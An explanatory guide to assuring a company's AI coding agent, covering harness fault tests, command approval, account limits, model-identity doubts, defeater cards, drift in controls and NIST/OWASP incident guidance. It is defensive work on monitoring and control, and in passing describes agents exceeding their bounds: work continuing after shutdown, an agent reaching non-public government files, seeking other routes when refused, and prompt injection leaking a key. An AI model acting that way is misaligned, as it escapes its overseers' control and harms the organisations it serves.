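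Whether 20 violations a year are tolerable depends on what the agent can access. If it can access only one repository, most violations would probably take somebody an afternoon to fix, but a single violation could be disastrous if the agent can access the production database.

The engineer also counted attempts that the harness blocked, and found none. A count of completed violations alone would have measured the model and the harness together, so it would have lost its value when the harness failed its own test.

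The company may have to narrow its top claim even if the deployment passes the trial. The trial used only the company's web repository and tickets of up to two hours, so the claim becomes "The coding agent, as configured on the stated date, is acceptably safe for writing and testing changes to the web repository, on tickets of up to two hours." The company can extend the claim to other repositories after testing the agent on them.

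### A failure: the permission check

The engineer caused four faults in the permission check, five times each. The harness blocked the harmless test command when the check had stopped, when it returned an unreadable answer and when its rule file was missing. When the check was slow, the harness ran the command all five times.

The manager can't keep the claim on the grounds that the check was too slow for only six of 30,000 commands last month. Nobody was attacking the agent that month, and an attacker could slow the check on purpose. The company also can't treat the failure as a small probability in the bound on risk. It knows the assumption is false, so that probability is 1 and the bound gives no information.

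The best response is to correct the harness and repeat the tests. If the fix takes a month, the company can turn off auto-approval in the meantime, so that no command runs until a developer approves it. This change needs a test too, because the approval prompt might depend on the same slow check. The engineer slows the check again with auto-approval off, and this time no command runs without a developer's approval.

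The claim now depends on a new assumption, that developers read what they approve. If 25 developers share 1,000 commands a day, each has to judge 40. The manager plants 20 harmless commands that no ticket requires. Developers refuse 16 and approve the other four, so the company shouldn't rely on approval alone. It also removes the agent account's rights to delete branches and push to the main branch, and the repository server enforces both limits whatever the harness does.

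The claim gains two conditions: "…provided that a developer approves every command before it runs, and that the agent's account can't delete branches or push to main." Once the harness passes all four fault tests, the company can restore auto-approval for a short list of commands, such as running the tests. It should keep the restrictions on the agent's account, because they cause little inconvenience and would still limit the damage if the harness failed again.

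### No test available: the identity of the model

The weekly prompts have raised no alarm in the 12 weeks since the trial. This is reasonable evidence that the provider hasn't switched models in that time, so the company can keep using its own scope results. But it isn't evidence that the provider is serving the model its safety testers assessed. The company therefore depends on the provider's word for anything that only the provider tested, mainly hidden aims and tampering with the weights.

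Three kinds of document can partly replace the missing test. Their strength ratings are judgements about this assumption and would differ for other assumptions.

| Substitute | What it can support | Strength | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit report | An outsider examined the provider's controls during a stated period | Strong if the auditor traced the served weights to the assessed ones, weak if the audit covered only general security | Anything outside the audit's scope or after its period |
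| Contract | The provider has a duty to serve a given model and announce changes | Moderate, because a breach is costly only if somebody discovers it | Whether the provider complies |
| Published commitment | The provider has stated what a model ID means | Weak to moderate, because the provider can revise the page | Everything the wording omits |

The company should read an audit report's scope before its conclusion. Cloud providers commonly supply SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines controls such as who can access systems and how staff approve changes. A SOC 2 report doesn't have to cover which model answered a request. An outside review of a safety report may rely on claims the reviewer couldn't check, as when METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust.

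A contract is most useful for covering what a provider's published commitments leave out. Anthropic's promise about model IDs, for example, doesn't cover routing or safety classifiers. A customer could ask for notice of changes to these, a ban on fallback without the customer's consent, and a right to see the relevant part of any audit. Such terms may not be easy to get. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a NIST workshop in May with more than 400 participants identified a need for stronger contract provisions on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities.

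When a notice period starts matters as much as how long it is. If it starts when the provider discovers an incident, it doesn't protect the customer until then. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and that Services Australia heard about it only on 10 September. The company should therefore keep its own checks running even with a good contract.

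The top claim now reads: "The coding agent, as configured on the stated date, is acceptably safe for writing and testing changes to the web repository, on tickets of up to two hours, provided that a developer approves every command before it runs, that the agent's account can't delete branches or push to main, and that the provider serves the model it assessed." The manager can enforce the conditions about command approval and account access. The condition about the provider is still an assumption, so the manager either accepts it knowingly or refuses to approve the deployment.

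### Recording the open doubt on a defeater card

A register row has little room to explain an unresolved doubt, so the company writes it up on a defeater card. Gohar and colleagues derived 16 criteria for the card from 46 papers. Their card starts with basic data, followed by fields grouped under six questions. The card for the model's identity might look like this.

| Part of the card | Illustrative entry |
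|---|---|
| Basic data | ID-01, model identity, evidence-based, version 1.0, date of approval, status open |
| What? | Challenges the claim that the provider's safety tests apply to the coding agent. The served model may differ from the assessed one. Source: the company's own review, no known incident |
| Why? | The company can't inspect the weights. Severity is high for hidden aims and tampering, and lower for ordinary mistakes, which the company's trial covers |
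| Who? | A security engineer and a procurement manager. Neither has run a large model in production |
| When? | Throughout use, and above all after a change of model ID, host or fallback |
| Where? | The provider's servers, for every ticket |
| How? | Contract term and weekly prompts. The prompts would probably miss a swap in a small share of requests. Remaining risk: a model with untested hidden behaviour writes code for the company |
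| Comments | The procurement manager considers the contract sufficient. The security engineer disagrees |

A later reviewer can see from the entry under "Who?" that nobody with experience of serving models has looked at the problem. The comment records a disagreement that "accepted" alone would have hidden.

One of the published examples, a card for a drone, shows how the format can expose an assumption. The safety argument relied on several sensors to compensate for each other's errors. The card records that combining badly calibrated sensors amplifies the errors they share. The countermeasure is to keep the camera away from the sun's glare, but this isn't available on all airframes, and the doubt remains open. The paper's text and the card also number the challenged claim differently, and in a real safety case that mismatch could send a reviewer to the wrong claim.

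The format has had little testing. Gohar and colleagues discuss two examples in detail and leave user studies for later. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors fill in cards for trivial doubts and omit serious ones. The register partly guards against this, because every row whose result is "failed" or "unknown" should lead to a card or a change in the claim. It can't reveal doubts about an assumption that has no row.

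### Owners, new models and piled-up exceptions

The register will go out of date, and laboratories probably have the same problem. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by researchers at Oxford, SaferAI and elsewhere, reconstructed a generic frontier laboratory from public documents and applied three methods from systems safety. One looks for parts missing from a published plan, another for ways a control could act wrongly or too late, and the third for problems that build up through ordinary variation without anything breaking.

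The published plans included four duties without a named person or team:

- keeping the access policy current
- assessing catastrophic risk and filing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents

The laboratories may have assigned these duties internally. The documents described the controls that enforce the rules, such as the sandbox and the list of allowed commands, but not who writes the rules. They also named somebody who could temporarily extend a deployment before an audit, but did not name anyone who could cut one back.

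The company can easily have the same gaps. Its security engineer owns the enforcement row, but somebody also has to decide which commands are auto-approved. When the permission check failed, somebody needed the authority to withdraw auto-approval that afternoon without waiting for a meeting. The register should name both people.

A new model creates a sudden gap in monitoring, because staff tuned the monitors to the old one. For example, the company's weekly review might look for repeated failed pushes because the old model kept trying when the server refused. A new model might try once and then look for another route, and the review would miss this behaviour. A new model therefore reopens the enforcement and records rows as well as the rows on behaviour and identity.

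Exceptions build up more slowly. Suppose the company has four exceptions to its permission rules on the day of approval. Six months later it has 22, and 15 of them have no end date. Each had a sensible reason, but the engineer who approved it didn't see the others. Meanwhile, staff may have deleted alarms that never fired, and the same reviewers may be handling twice as many code changes. According to the analysis, these adjustments respond to the same pressures and weaken all the controls in the same direction. Safeguards that were fairly independent at approval may therefore miss the same things a year later.

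A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation first tends to confirm its stated intent, even with plenty of time to review, so the approval prompt should show the command before the explanation. People also gradually come to judge the agent's new changes against the code and tests it has already written. To counter this, the company can keep some tests that no agent has written or edited.

The analysis recommends that auditors track figures over time. Useful figures for the company are the number and age of exceptions, how long someone takes to respond to an alert, the number of agent-written changes per reviewer, and the quality of a sample of reviews. The company could reopen the enforcement row whenever there are more than ten exceptions or any exception is older than 90 days.

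The analysis rests on limited evidence. The team worked from descriptions of how laboratories are supposed to operate and has not confirmed that any of the patterns occur in practice. Some of the candidate scenarios came from language models, and the method behind the drift findings assumes that nobody, including the agent, is trying to defeat the controls. The company can still check the findings easily because it has its own list of exceptions.

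Owners also have to learn of changes quickly. Dykstra proposes "invalidation latency" as one measure of whether accountability survives change. The company could measure it as the time between a change and the reopening of the affected row. If the harness updates itself on Tuesday and the security engineer finds out on Friday, the agent has worked for three days under an argument that no longer applies. A script that compares version numbers with the register every hour would cut the delay to an hour at most. There is less research to draw on here than elsewhere. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and found that only 14 focused mainly on whether the evidence stays valid over time, compared with 105 on behaviour.

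### What NIST and OWASP ask of deployers

In October 2026, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but says the practices "may also apply to deployers". CAISSI was previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a recent executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

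Several practices in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* match rows in the register, including limiting access to what the task needs, keeping a strict network allowlist, placing decoys that reveal an agent outside its bounds, and attacking the organisation's own monitors to test them. The practices also recommend sending network traffic through a monitored gateway and, before restarting agents after an incident, confirming that monitors, logging, the allowlist and the shutdown mechanism all work. If the agent's requests to the provider pass through the gateway in plain text, the gateway is another hop to include in the path row.

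The company's register has no row for shutdown. An engineer tests shutdown by stopping the agent in the middle of a ticket. The agent stops within four seconds, but a build it had queued starts two minutes later using the agent's key. The shutdown procedure therefore also has to revoke the key and cancel queued work.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed. If a malicious ticket made the coding agent leak a key, the definition would not cover the leak, so the company needs a broader one for its own reporting.

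TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* adds that the practices name four layers to monitor (model, harness, host and network) but omit the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The writer co-founded a security company and may have an interest in making this point, but it is sound, because the company deploying the agent already relies on account logs to check the agent's own logs. The article also says that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A company that deletes its audit logs after 90 days would have lost the early evidence by then.

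CAISI's other work on agents in 2026 has mostly been gathering information. In January it asked for views on how to secure AI agents, and in March NIST (2026) described both gaps in monitoring deployed AI systems and calls for more guidance.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, its list of risks for agents, in December 2025. OWASP says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed. The company can look for missing rows by matching each risk on the list to a row or writing down why it doesn't apply. A match shows only that the company has considered the risk. The company still has to choose its own pass marks, such as the 60 obstructed tickets.

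Some of the rows missing from the register concern things nobody sees in daily use. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) followed one operator and one platform. Testing changes in a test environment worked well for visible behaviour, but the clearest failures involved backups, the running of audits, the completeness of monitoring and automated recovery. A single case can't show how common this is. But the company's claim about lost code depends on the unstated assumption that its backups work, so the register should have a row for them, with a test in which an engineer restores the repository on a separate machine.

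Infosecurity Magazine suggests an exercise that checks several rows at once. The company picks one consequential action from last week and tries, using only existing records, to reconstruct the sequence of events and establish which agent acted, what it was allowed to do, why the action was permitted and what the agent had read beforehand. Suppose an engineer picks a forced overwrite of a feature branch. The logs identify the agent, the ticket and the developer who approved the command, but not which version of the permission rules was in force. Somebody has edited the rules since, so the engineer can't tell whether they allowed the overwrite at the time. The harness should therefore record the rule version with every decision.
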